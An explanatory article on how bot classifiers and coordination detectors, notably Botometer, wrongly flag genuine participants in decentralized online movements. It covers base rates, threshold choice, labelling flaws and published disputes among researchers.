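# False attribution of coordination in decentralized online movements by automated detection

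## What it means to call an online movement coordinated

Social media companies, researchers and governments use software to search for influence operations, which are organized and usually covert efforts to sway public opinion or debate. The software picks out accounts that post like machines or like one another, and analysts then infer who is behind them. But genuine participants in a decentralized movement, in which many people act for a shared cause without a central body directing them, can produce the same patterns. On a busy day, they can post bursts of identical messages and all repeat the same handful of accounts. An analyst who mistakes such a movement for a directed campaign has made a false attribution of coordination. Analysts can also mistake a directed campaign for a popular movement.

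Around noon on the day of a protest, thousands of people who have never met might share the same images under the same hashtag, many within a minute or two of one another. An outside observer who sees the posts, account names and times can conclude little more than that the posts were alike and close together. An organizer may have asked everyone to post at noon, the images may have been at the top of everyone's feed, or one person with a script may run a large share of the accounts. The public record could look much the same in each case.

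On 17 October 2026, Instagram suspended the account of the No Kings Coalition, a group that organizes protests against President Trump, during a day of protest that the coalition said drew millions of people to nearly 3,000 events. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account went offline at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. It was down for about 90 minutes, and the organizers could not post again until after 5 p.m. A spokesman for Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, called the suspension an error and said that posting, sharing or commenting at very high frequency can trigger automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the spokesman gave a different cause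 a day later. He said a tool from Claude, the AI system made by Anthropic, had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags in bursts at about four times the normal rate, which looked like bot traffic. He did not say who was running the tool.

Even if a program had run the coalition's account and written its posts, we could not infer anything from that about the people in the streets, including whether anyone had told them to be there. Getting from "this traffic looks automated" to "this movement is a campaign" takes several more steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

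### Five separate claims

Someone who calls a movement "coordinated" may have any of these in mind:

- The accounts are automated. Software produces their posts or reactions, which makes them bots.
- The accounts are coordinated. They act together because of a plan or an instruction, as distinct from merely acting alike.
- The accounts are inauthentic. They mislead others about who is behind them.
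- Somebody leads them, in the sense of directing what the group does.
- A sponsor, such as a state, a company or a political party, directs the activity from behind.

Each claim in the list can be true while the next one is false. People probably infer each claim from the one before it so easily because all of them would be true of a network of bots that a government runs under false names.

An account can be automated without being coordinated. A newspaper that lets a program post every headline openly, under its own name, is running a bot, but the account need not act in concert with any other. *It is not all automated and false* (Kermani, Mahdi Soltani and colleagues, 2026), a study of Persian-language Twitter, similarly warns that being a bot does not put an account in a disinformation campaign. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (Nizzoli, Tardelli and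 colleagues, 2020) analyzed some 11 million tweets from about 1.2 million users and reported that coordination and automation were orthogonal, so a high score on one did not predict the other.

Coordination can be honest, and activists often plan together openly. In June 2020, teenagers on TikTok organized to reserve tickets for a Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend, which inflated the expected turnout and left the campaign with rows of empty seats. The teenagers misled the Trump campaign, but *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 papers, reports that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them, because they used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. He was referring to the company's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour,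 a term Facebook popularized in 2018 for accounts that both work together and mislead others about who they are. By the time of its *December 2020 Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2021), Facebook also required fake accounts to be central to the operation.

Accounts flagged as coordinated can differ widely in what they do. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026) searched 4.5 million tweets posted by about 1.5 million users in late 2023 and flagged 541 accounts in 11 groups. They then checked the claims in 191 heavily amplified posts from those groups and found 12 misleading posts, all from three groups. The other groups mostly did advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals, so it would have been wrong to call most of the groups disinformation networks. The figure of 541 is a poor guide to how common coordination is, because the researchers deliberately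 kept only the most similar pairs of accounts.

That study also shows a problem with the word "coordinated". Elmas and colleagues inferred coordination from similarity, as most of the field does. Nizzoli and colleagues go further and define coordination as a "latent, suspicious, or remarkable similarity" between users. Mannocci and colleagues list ten working definitions from the literature, and seven of them require only similar or closely timed behaviour, not a plan or a shared purpose. This is a reasonable way to build a measuring tool, but it can mislead newspaper readers who see the phrase "coordinated accounts" and picture someone giving orders. People with the same convictions and the same news feed will score as similar too. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) points out that some methods return a "coordinated" group even from accounts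 that act independently.

An account can be inauthentic without being coordinated, as when one person uses one invented persona to deceive people. It can also be inauthentic without being harmful. Mannocci and colleagues classify participants in the Arab Spring as "inauthentic" because they hid their identities from government surveillance, but as "harmless" because of what they were trying to do. Most people who hear the word "inauthentic" fear astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support and does not require bots. CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021) recounts a case from Facebook's own files in which a US marketing firm, whose clients included the conservative group Turning Point USA, hired teenagers to pose as unaffiliated voters and write comments. Even a perfect bot detector would not have flagged any of them, because they were human.

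Planned action can do without a leader as well. In January 2021 small investors on Reddit agreed among themselves to buy shares in GameStop, a retailer whose stock several hedge funds had bet against. The price surged and the funds lost heavily, yet no central authority told the participants what to do. Mannocci and colleagues call this decentralized orchestration. They contrast it with a botnet, where one operator commands all the accounts, and with viral trends, where people copy what they see and nobody has organized anything. (They count the last as a kind of coordinated behaviour too, which the stricter sense of the word would exclude.)

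A protest can have leaders who organize it and give interviews but take orders from no sponsor. Sponsorship is harder to establish when activity is covert, because investigators may know a good deal about the operators and still not know whom they work for. Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, distinguished between linking activity to the person or group with operational responsibility for it and tying that group to a real-world sponsor. His essay appears in *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, a collection of Facebook posts (2018). To describe degrees of sponsorship, he used a ten-step scale from the scholar Jason Healey that runs from "state-prohibited", where a government actively tries to stop the activity, to "state-integrated", where the people doing it are part of the government. He put the Russian military hackers of 2016 at the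 integrated end. He did not rate the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that ran fake American accounts around that year's US election. He wrote that its relationship with the Russian government was a matter of public debate, and that most people seemed to put it between "state-encouraged" and "state-ordered".

Conversely, a campaign can serve a state without consisting of fake accounts. During the protests that followed the death of Mahsa Amini in Iranian custody in September 2022, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards spoke of having two thousand cyber battalions, which made bots a natural suspicion. Kermani and colleagues had five coders manually review the accounts behind the most popular Persian tweets of the first two months. The coders identified 1,388 accounts on the regime's side and judged 84% of them probably not coordinated. Most belonged to real people who supported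 the government and were often abusive about it. The sample contains only tweets that drew more than a thousand likes in a day, so the finding applies to widely read accounts and does not rule out a mass of little-read bots.

### Accounts and movements

Every claim on the list can be about particular accounts or about a movement as a whole, and a claim that is true of the accounts can become false when someone applies it to the movement on the same evidence. The best-documented example is a counter-protest in Washington in August 2018.

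On 31 July 2018, Facebook announced in a post titled *Removing Bad Actors on Facebook* that it had removed 32 pages and accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. One was a page named "Resisters". An Internet Research Agency account had been one of its administrators for seven minutes, and another had shared one of its events. Facebook did not consider these links enough to name the agency, or anyone else, as the operator. The page had also created an event for a protest against "Unite the Right 2", a far-right rally, and its fake administrators had persuaded the administrators of five legitimate pages to co-host the event. By the time Facebook disabled it, about 2,600 users had marked themselves as interested and more than 600 had said they would go.

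Nobody seems to have doubted the other hosts. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which was helping Facebook with the case, wrote in *#TrollTracker* (2018) that it did not suspect any of them of being inauthentic. The organizers were angry anyway. In a story carried by WGBH (2018), they told a reporter that they had been planning the protest since June, mostly offline and among activists who already knew one another. Afterwards they had to set up a new event page and explain that the march was still on. Thousands of people came, while roughly two dozen attended the rally they were opposing. In messages that DCist (2018) reproduced, the coalition conceded that Resisters had created the event. Local groups had then filled it with their own text, graphics and videos.

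So Facebook had good grounds to say that a fake page had set up the event. The press was wrong to call it a "fake event", a label one organizer complained about. Both conclusions rest on the same evidence, which is the event page and an administrator who held that role for seven minutes.

A movement can also include both official and sincere participants, so that no single label fits everyone in it. *Disinformation during Conflict*, the Syrian case in the slides of *Beyond Bots and Trolls Understanding Disinformation as Collaborative Work*, maps a year of retweets about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organization targeted by a long campaign of hostile stories. The hostile side of the map included government officials, government media and some journalists, but few bots or trolls (people who post to disrupt or deceive, sometimes for pay). Most of the accounts appeared to belong to sincere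 activists. It would therefore be mostly false to call the campaign's participants fake, even though state media took part.

### What an error rate does to a large crowd

Even a detector with a low error rate makes many mistakes when it checks a large crowd. The false positive rate is the share of genuine cases that the detector wrongly flags. Sensitivity is the share of fakes that it catches. The base rate is the share of all cases that are fake. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fake, which is usually what a reader wants to know.

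Bayes' rule gives the answer:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 accounts, 1% are fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine accounts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
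| All accounts | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Of the 5,850 flagged accounts, 900 are fake. Precision is therefore about 15%, and roughly 17 of every 20 flagged accounts belong to genuine people. Catching all 1,000 fakes would raise precision only to about 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%. Precision also depends on how common fake accounts are. If 10% of the accounts were fake, two-thirds of those flagged by the original detector would be fake.

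The same detector will flag about 500 people in a movement of 10,000 that contains no fakes. A headline announcing 500 suspected bots in the protest would report the output accurately, but all 500 would be real people. Flagged accounts can therefore be evidence of fakes only if there are clearly more of them than the error rate predicts. With these error rates, the estimated share of fakes is the flagged share minus 5%, divided by 85%. If the detector flagged 1,000 of the 10,000, the estimate would be around 590 fakes, but the calculation would not identify which of the 1,000 they were.

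The same calculation can be applied to figures in the news. Just before the US midterm elections, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported in *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) on a company's finding about the Georgia governor's race. At times, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts that the company classed as inauthentic. For simplicity, each reply is treated here as coming from a different account, so a quarter of the accounts were flagged. If the company's method catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine accounts, about 24% of the accounts are fake. If it wrongly flags 20% of genuine accounts, about 7% are fake. If it wrongly flags 25%, the result is compatible with no fakes at all.

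A detector's false positive rate also varies with the accounts it is applied to, so it can be higher in use than in its developers' tests. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, built a classifier that identified new activity from disinformation campaigns it had been trained on with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect.) On activity unlike its training data, the score fell to 0.71, mainly because false positives increased. False positives may also rise on the day of a protest, when genuine people post faster and more alike than usual. Researchers call a genuine case that closely resembles the target a hard negative. If a detector hasn't been tested on hard negatives, its false positive rate is unknown for the situation in which it matters most.

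### The operation that goes unnoticed

The table also shows that a hundred fakes got through. Demanding more evidence before flagging an account reduces false accusations but also lets more fakes escape. Iannucci and colleagues add the two kinds of error together and show that no test can keep the sum low when the group is small enough and its signal faint enough.

Facebook reported in its May 2021 *Threat Report* that it had removed more than 150 covert influence operations since 2017. They were both foreign and domestic, and those running them included governments, commercial firms and politicians. Operations that go unnoticed also harm genuine movements. Before the 2016 US election, the Internet Research Agency set up groups devoted to Black Lives Matter and other causes, and real supporters posted in them sincerely. These supporters gave their time and credibility to groups whose owners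 were deceiving them, so their movements had good reason to want the operation found.

Investigators can also miss a harmful campaign because they are testing the wrong claim. CJR describes an internal Facebook document about Stop the Steal, the campaign that preceded the attack on the US Congress on 6 January 2021. According to the document, the company's emphasis on removing fake accounts had kept it from acting against real people who were plotting an insurrection. A better bot detector would not have helped, because the accounts were authentic.

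### Who makes these claims

Platforms make many attributions of coordination, and they hold evidence that outsiders lack, such as the technical signals that link one account to another. But Facebook acknowledged in 2018 that law enforcement agencies could draw connections beyond the platform that its own staff could not. It also declined to judge the political motives of states because it had neither the intelligence nor the human sources to do so. Security firms and research groups also give platforms tips. In July 2018, the security company FireEye alerted Facebook to a network of pages and accounts from Iran, and Facebook's own investigation then found more. Journalists pass on such findings and sometimes make their own.

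Platforms do not always classify the same activity in the same way. Google and Twitter reported Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against the Hong Kong democracy movement, as an influence or information operation. Reddit saw it as low-quality, one-sided content and, as Mannocci and colleagues note, did not treat it as a violation of its rules.

*Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) contrasts X's takedown of Chinese bots with the research capacity that the United States has dismantled, including the State Department's Global Engagement Center. DiResta has a stake in the argument because she helped run the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford Internet Observatory started and which a State Department official has accused of serving as a proxy for government censorship. If she is right about the loss, platforms and commercial vendors now make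 a larger share of the claims of coordination, and fewer people outside those companies can check them.

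## How bot classifiers mislabel people

Outsiders cannot see whether software runs an account, so they have to estimate it from the account's profile and posts. For years, many researchers relied on Botometer, a free service from Indiana University that scores Twitter accounts, to make that estimate. Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, searched Google Scholar for the tool's past and present names and got 1,720 results. Much of what we know about the errors of bot classifiers therefore comes from tests of this one tool.

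### How Botometer arrives at a score

The Indiana team released the tool in May 2014 under the name BotOrNot. Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016), in *BotOrNot*, describe its output as the extent to which an account resembles the known characteristics of social bots. A high score therefore means that an account looks like accounts somebody has already labelled as bots. Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017), in *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, set out how the scoring works:

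1. The developers start with labelled accounts. Their first training set had about 15,000 bots, which other researchers had caught with decoy accounts, and 16,000 humans.
2. For each account, a program collects up to 200 recent tweets and up to 100 tweets that mention it. From these and the profile it computes 1,150 features, such as the number of digits in the user name, the age of the account, the time between tweets and the emotional tone of the wording.
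3. The developers train a random forest on the features. A decision tree sorts accounts by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. A random forest pools the verdicts of many trees, here 100, that differ because each sees a different random part of the data.
4. For a new account, the forest returns a score between 0 and 1. The website shows it on a scale from 0 to 5.

From version 3 on, the tool also gave a "complete automation probability". According to Gallwitz and Kreil, the ordinary score amounts to assuming that roughly half of all accounts are bots, while the new figure uses Bayes' rule with a base rate of 15%. If an account scores 0.76 and the score is well calibrated, the account's features are 0.76 ÷ 0.24, or about 3.2, times as common among bots as among humans. If 15% of accounts are bots, the probability that this one is a bot is (3.2 × 0.15) ÷ (3.2 × 0.15 + 0.85),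 or about 36%. If 1% are bots, it is about 3%.

The 15% figure came from the tool itself. Varol and colleagues scored 14 million active English-language accounts, using the cut-off that best separated bots from humans in their labelled data. They estimated that between 9% and 15% of the accounts were bots, depending on the training data. Gallwitz and Kreil point out that nobody had verified those results by hand. Varol and colleagues had also compared their first model with human labels, and the two agreed 86% of the time after the result was weighted to match the 14 million accounts. The model and the labellers therefore disagreed on about 14% of accounts, which is close to the upper estimate for bots. People mislabelled as bots and bots mislabelled as people may partly cancel out in the total, but we cannot assume that they do.

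### Error rates on accounts of known type

To measure errors, Varol and colleagues had 3,000 more accounts labelled by hand, with 300 from each tenth of the score range. At the best cut-off, the classifier called 15% of the human accounts bots and missed 11% of the bots. If 15% of all accounts are bots, these error rates mean that only about half of the flagged accounts are bots. But the researchers deliberately sampled a much larger share of borderline cases than Twitter as a whole contains, so the false positive rate on ordinary accounts was probably lower.

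The researchers then looked at which humans the classifier had got wrong. Some posted through apps connected to other platforms. Others were unusually active and retweeted a lot. Organizations also caused errors, because several people may share an account and use scheduling tools, and so did people who tweeted in more than one language. A protest movement is likely to contain all of these. (Very frequent posting was also Meta's first explanation for suspending the No Kings account.)

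Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tried to give Botometer an easy test. They collected 4,134 accounts in five sets: members of the US Congress, members of the German parliament, openly declared bots, a small group of German-language bots, and the accounts that Varol and colleagues had labelled. They used a script to request a score for every account each day for three months in 2019.

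Botometer scored a randomly chosen declared bot higher than a randomly chosen American politician 93% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For German bots and German politicians, the figure was 76%. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then resampled their data so that 15% of the accounts were bots, and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study of German politics had used. Across all five sets, 59% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 80% of the bots. When they used only the German politicians and the declared bots, 24% of the flagged accounts were bots, and the tool missed about 90% of the bots.

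These figures imply that Botometer wrongly flagged only 5% to 6% of the German politicians. Even so, three out of four flagged accounts belonged to people. A strict threshold reduced the false positives, but it reduced the number of bots caught even more.

Classifications also depended on the date of the query, so two researchers who scored the same parliament a week apart could have published different lists of bots. Over the three months, 27% of the declared bots scored above 0.76 on at least one day and below it on another. The same was true of 7% of the German politicians and fewer than 1% of the American politicians.

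Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might really use automation. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser rechecked the 27 politicians whom the tool had wrongly flagged and found one who did use automation, having linked her Facebook account so that her posts also appeared on Twitter. Most of the rest had hardly tweeted during the period.

When Gallwitz and Kreil ran the members of Congress through Botometer in April 2018, it rated 47% of them above 0.5, the most common threshold for calling an account a bot. In May 2019 it rated only 0.4% that high. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans, though they don't show this. Botometer was much less accurate on other groups that same month. It flagged 12% of Nobel laureates, 18% of Reuters journalists and 36% of the staff of the German news agency dpa as bots.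 It also classified 61% of the bots from one public collection as human.

In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023; journal version 2025), Cresci, Yang and colleagues object to testing detectors on members of Congress. They argue that media teams often use special software to run prominent people's accounts, so a detector's results on Congress may not be a good guide to its results on ordinary users. (Yang and a co-author, Menczer, helped develop Botometer.) The objection is fair as far as the size of the error goes, but it does little to defend using detectors on movements, because unions, charities and local protest groups run their accounts in a similar way.

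### What people found when they looked at the flagged accounts

The direct way to find out how many mistakes a detector makes in an actual study is to examine the accounts it flagged. A test on politicians or Nobel laureates cannot show this.

Gallwitz and Kreil checked a claim about social bots in German politics. Keller and Klinger (2019) had reported that the share of social bots among the followers of seven German parties rose from 7.1% to 9.9% during the 2017 election campaign. In May 2019, Gallwitz and Kreil downloaded the parties' followers again and ran Botometer with the same threshold of 0.76. It flagged 270,572 of 521,991 accounts, or 51.8%. They sorted the flagged accounts by score, took every 2,500th, and checked the resulting 109 accounts by hand. They found no social bots. More than a fifth of the accounts had tweeted only once, and they found that any new account with one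 tweet scored close to the maximum. Many others had been inactive for months or years, and six had let a mobile game post on their behalf.

Gallwitz and Kreil also checked the accounts flagged as bots in a study of vaccine tweets by Dunn and colleagues (2020), who had shared their list. Everyone on the list had recently tweeted about vaccines, so errors were less likely to result from an account having only one tweet or a long silence. Of the 121 accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil could still examine, 116 showed no sign of automation. Many belonged to doctors and public health researchers who tweeted under their own names. At least two people were on the list because they had shared an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog, which contained the word "vaccinations". The other five accounts used some automation, but none spread criticism of vaccines. Gallwitz and Kreil also report on two research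 teams that checked Botometer's output in their own studies of the pandemic.

| Accounts studied | Flagged accounts inspected | Automated accounts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Followers of German parties | 109 | None, apart from cross-posting and game apps |
| People tweeting about vaccines, 2017–2019 | 121 | 5 |
| People debating masks | 29 | None |
| People tweeting about Covid vaccines | 68 | 1 |

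The vaccine study also shows that a classifier with a low error rate can still produce a list made up mostly of false positives. Botometer scored about 5.1 million accounts and flagged 198,000 of them as bots. If the sample is representative, around 190,000 of those were people, which means the tool wrongly flagged less than 4% of the humans it scored. Nearly everyone on the list was still human because there were so few bots among the accounts. These errors don't undermine Dunn and colleagues' conclusion that bots played a limited role.

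Cresci and colleagues dispute much of this. They note that Gallwitz and Kreil inspected only 0.04% of the flagged party followers, ignored suspended accounts, and counted people who cross-posted through apps as human, although many detectors define any partly automated account as a bot. They also say that the German exercise was not a replication because it used a different version of Botometer on a different set of followers.

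The first of these objections is weak, because a sample's reliability depends on how many accounts it contains and hardly at all on what fraction of the total they are. With no bots among 109 accounts, the true share among all those flagged is unlikely to be above 3%. Missing accounts and definitions matter more, but not enough to make the bot counts accurate. In the vaccine study, 11 of the 132 accounts selected had disappeared. Even if all 11 were bots, 88% of the sample was human. Among the party followers, Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight accounts that may have got their scores by cross-posting or using game apps. Counting all eight as bots would still leave 93% of the sample mislabelled.

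The objection about versions is sound, because the 2019 version of Botometer flagged the 109 accounts, while Keller and Klinger had used an earlier one. Gallwitz and Kreil go beyond their evidence when they conclude that the best guess for the number of social bots among the parties' followers is zero. They do add that Keller and Klinger could not give them one credible example of a bot when asked. They go further still when they say that nobody has produced a credible example of a malicious social bot. Cresci and colleagues cite several studies whose findings led platforms to remove accounts, or matched removals that the platforms had made independently.

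### How a threshold presupposes the answer

Gallwitz and Kreil also make an argument that applies to any version of the tool. Researchers typically collect the accounts that tweeted about an issue, score them, pick a threshold, and report the share above it as the share of bots. They can get almost any result by moving the threshold. Among the German party followers, a threshold of 0.76 gave a bot share of 51.8%, and 0.5 gave 67%.

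Picking the threshold on principle doesn't remove the problem. To make as few mistakes as possible, a classifier should call an account a bot only if

p × P(features | bot) > (1 − p) × P(features | human)

where p is the share of bots in the population. If the score is calibrated for a population that is half bots, this works out to a simple rule: the best threshold is 1 − p. A threshold of 0.5 is right if half the accounts are bots, and 0.76 is right if 24% are. Researchers need to know p to choose the threshold, and p is what they set out to measure. The complete automation probability has the same difficulty, since it puts in 15% for p from the start.

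The argument works against studies that only count the accounts above a threshold. In principle, researchers can correct the count for the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, as in the earlier example of a movement of 10,000. This works at any threshold, as long as someone has measured both rates on the same kind of accounts.

The correction can be useless in practice if the detector is poor. For the German politicians and declared bots, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's results imply a sensitivity of about 10% and a false positive rate of 5% to 6%. The correction divides by the gap between these two rates, and with a gap this small, one extra percentage point of flagged accounts raises the estimated share of bots by 20 points or more. Gallwitz and Kreil say a bot count is reliable only if bots and humans hardly overlap in their features. That condition is stricter than the mathematics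 requires, but it may be roughly right for Botometer.

Botometer's own website, as quoted by Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, warned that "it's tempting to set some arbitrary threshold score" and advised against treating everything above it as a bot. In *Botometer 101* (2022), a guide for social scientists, Yang, Ferrara and Menczer recommend that researchers always check part of the results by hand, advice that Cresci and colleagues repeat. *Social Bots* (2023), a later chapter from the Botometer team, says the best solution for accounts unlike the training data is to label a batch of bots and humans from the setting under study and train a new classifier on them, but concedes that this is often not feasible.

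The two sides disagree less about method than their tone suggests. Both want people to look at the accounts, and Cresci and colleagues list "social bot detection is a solved task" among the field's misconceptions. The two sides differ over how much of the published work to keep. A study that reports a Botometer count without checking the accounts by hand meets neither side's standard.

### Where the labels come from

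A bot classifier can be only as good as the labels it is trained on, and nobody has a reliable source of those labels. An account's owner knows whether software runs it, and the platform may know, but everyone else has to guess, including the people who label the training data.

Varol and colleagues gave their annotators examples of bots and humans but no precise instructions. Annotators spent an average of a little over half a minute on each account. When two annotators judged the same account, they agreed 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Varol and colleagues took this as grounds for high confidence in the annotation, which seems generous. They calculated their 15% false positive rate against these labels, so some of the false positives may be bots that annotators mislabeled as human.

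By 2019 the public collection used to train Botometer held 57,155 accounts labelled as bots and 30,853 labelled as human. Gallwitz and Kreil traced the accounts to their sources and found that the largest group labelled as bots had been caught with decoy accounts in 2009 and 2010. The researchers who collected that group called the accounts "content polluters" and never claimed that they were automated. Other accounts were labelled as bots because they appeared to have joined "follow trains", in which political activists follow one another to gain followers quickly. This is a serious flaw for anyone studying a movement, because some of the model's examples of bots were probably human activists.

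In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) investigated why bot detectors did so well on standard datasets and so badly elsewhere. They tried very simple decision trees on datasets where complex models had near-perfect results. On one of the most widely used datasets, at least two different yes-or-no questions could each separate bots from humans with 98% accuracy. One of these questions worked because the humans in the dataset came from a project on using Twitter to detect natural disasters, and all of them had tweeted the word "earthquake".

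When a single question can separate the bots from the people in a dataset, a model trained on that dataset probably learns how the data was collected, since no one believes one question can tell bots from people in general. Hays and colleagues tested this by training larger models on one dataset and trying them on others, where they did poorly. Models trained on all the datasets but one also did poorly on the one left out. Even among bots of the same type, such as spam bots, simple rules could identify which dataset an account came from.

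Cresci and colleagues consider this criticism unfair to the field. They say Hays and colleagues tested only detectors that learn from labelled accounts one at a time, and ignored methods that look for groups of accounts behaving alike. They add that dataset builders can't avoid narrow datasets. Bots come in batches, and each batch has its own quirks because one operator made it. Nobody can draw a random sample of all bots, since the operators are hiding them. This explains why the datasets are narrow, but it also supports the practical conclusion of Hays and colleagues that a detector's accuracy on known bots is a poor guide to its accuracy on a crowd that nobody has labelled.

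### Calling opponents bots

Annotators' politics can also affect how they label accounts. Hays and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to judge an account to be a bot when they disagreed with its opinions. If annotators do the same, their bias can enter the training data, and a classifier can then reproduce it in scores that look objective. Nobody seems to have measured how much this has affected Botometer.

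Outside research, "you're a bot" has become a common insult. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2024) studied Twitter replies that accused an account of being a bot, and found that people increasingly used them to discredit and dehumanize others in political arguments. Elmas (2026), in *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*, studied how people privately look up accounts they suspect. He used Botometer's server logs from September 2020 to June 2023, which contained about 1.2 million checks of 835,000 accounts after he removed bulk queries.

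The people who ran these checks did not mainly look up accounts that fit the stereotype of a bot. Automatically generated names, which end in a long string of digits, were only slightly more common among the checked accounts (9.6%) than among Twitter accounts in general (8.8%). The checked accounts were older than average, had more followers, and were much more likely to post about politics, cryptocurrency or promotions. Fans of Korean pop groups, who post a lot and often repeat themselves, drew few checks. Elmas considers this consistent with people suspecting accounts more for what they advocate than for how automated they look, but he acknowledges that English-speaking users of the tool may not have come across these fans.

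Users sometimes suspected a whole community of being bots. In October 2022, Elon Musk polled his followers on a peace plan for Ukraine, and when the vote went against him he blamed a "bot attack". Later that month, over the same two days, many people ran Ukrainian- and Russian-language political accounts through a bot-detection tool, including the account of Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president who had publicly opposed the plan. Musk's remark may not have caused the checks, since his dispute with Ukrainian officials had also flared up again. The tool often correctly classified people as human, too. When at least five users checked the same account on one day and the account was mostly replying to others, its typical score was 0.48, lower than for accounts that mostly retweeted. Elmas suggests that when many users check a combative opponent, the account usually belongs to a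 human.

He also shows that public suspicion has some basis. Among the accounts that drew such a cluster of checks, 22% were suspended as of August 2026, compared with an estimated 13% of checked accounts in general. The other 78% had never been suspended or had been reinstated. These figures are not error rates for Botometer or its users, because Twitter suspends people for abuse as well as for automation, and people who look up an account may also report it.

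### After Twitter closed its data

Botometer depended on free data from Twitter, which ended free access for researchers in 2023. According to Elmas, public use of the tool fell from about 520 checks a day in June of that year to none by early July. The team brought it back in September 2024 as Botometer X, which provides only past scores. Cresci and colleagues point out that bot operators can carry on as before, while researchers have lost the fresh data they would need to train new detectors. Outsiders who doubt an old bot count, such as one from 2020, also can no longer download the accounts and score them again the way Gallwitz and Kreil did.

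Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) still used the old scores in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion*, a study of the Black Lives Matter protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd. They collected about 2.5 million tweets from the peak of the protests on 7 and 8 June 2020 and focused on 92,078 users at the core of the retweet network. They classified 50,982 of these users (55%) as bots and 27,221 as human, and left the rest as unknown. They report that the more ties a person's contacts had to bots during the peak, the sparser the links among that person's human contacts had become by September. The loss was concentrated among supporters of the movement.

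Li and colleagues labeled as bots most of the accounts at the core of one of the largest protest movements in American history. They counted an account as a bot if it scored above 0.65 on Botometer and at least one of several models they had trained also classified it as one. They give no error rate for these protest accounts and refer readers to an earlier paper for the models' performance. Requiring two detectors to agree helps only if their errors differ, and detectors trained on similar public datasets may well make the same errors. When they repeated the analysis with thresholds up to 0.75, the result about lost connections held, but the share of accounts labeled as bots fell as low as 42%. Neither result shows whether the flagged accounts were bots.

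Many of the supposed bots may well have been people. The study covers two days of intense activity and keeps only users with several retweet ties, which favours the heavy retweeters whom Varol and colleagues had found among their false positives. In September, 12% of the supposed bots were still retweeting about Black Lives Matter, compared with 5% of the accounts labelled human. Bots might do that, but so would committed activists. Botometer had also flagged a similar share of the German party followers, where a hand check of 109 accounts found no social bots. This evidence doesn't show that the protesters' accounts were genuine. Finding out would require reading through a random sample of the 50,982 accounts, and Li and colleagues describe no such check.

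If the accounts were bots, Li and colleagues may be right that automation damaged the movement. If many were very active people, the paper's main finding could instead mean that protesters close to the busiest part of the network at its peak drifted apart when the excitement was over.

Newer detectors still struggle with unfamiliar accounts. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) tested several recent detectors on accounts they already knew to be human or bot. The data came from an experiment in which people used a purpose-built social network for five days, alongside 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding detection. The researchers did not adapt the detectors to these accounts first, just as an analyst facing a new campaign would be unable to. Precision, the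 share of flagged accounts that were bots, ranged from 0.35 to 0.56. One detector flagged every account and still reached 0.51, because about half of the accounts in the test were bots, so the others did little better than chance, and some did worse.

The detector with the highest precision caught 60% of the bots and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, wrongly flagged about half of the people. The participants' own reports, pooled and weighted by how well each person did, reached a precision of 0.67 but missed about half of the bots. People and software mostly flagged different accounts. The detectors improved a great deal when La Gatta and colleagues retrained them on labelled accounts from the same experiment. This supports the Botometer team's advice to label accounts from the setting under study, but on a real platform those labels would rarely exist when a campaign begins.

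Commercial vendors that publish bot counts face the same difficulty. The claim about replies in the Georgia governor's race came from a company called Cyabra, and WSB-TV reported its figure of up to one in four without an error rate. That figure describes the worst periods, which included the week of a debate, not the race as a whole. Cyabra did not determine who ran the accounts, whether they were in the United States, or why they attacked both candidates. The company may have good evidence that it did not share with the station, but a viewer cannot tell from the report whether the accounts were fake or belonged to Georgians with strong opinions. Cyabra also said that hundreds of accounts showed signs of coordination, such as replying to the same conversations and posting within seconds of one another, but people watching the same debate do this too.

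## When similar behaviour is taken for coordination

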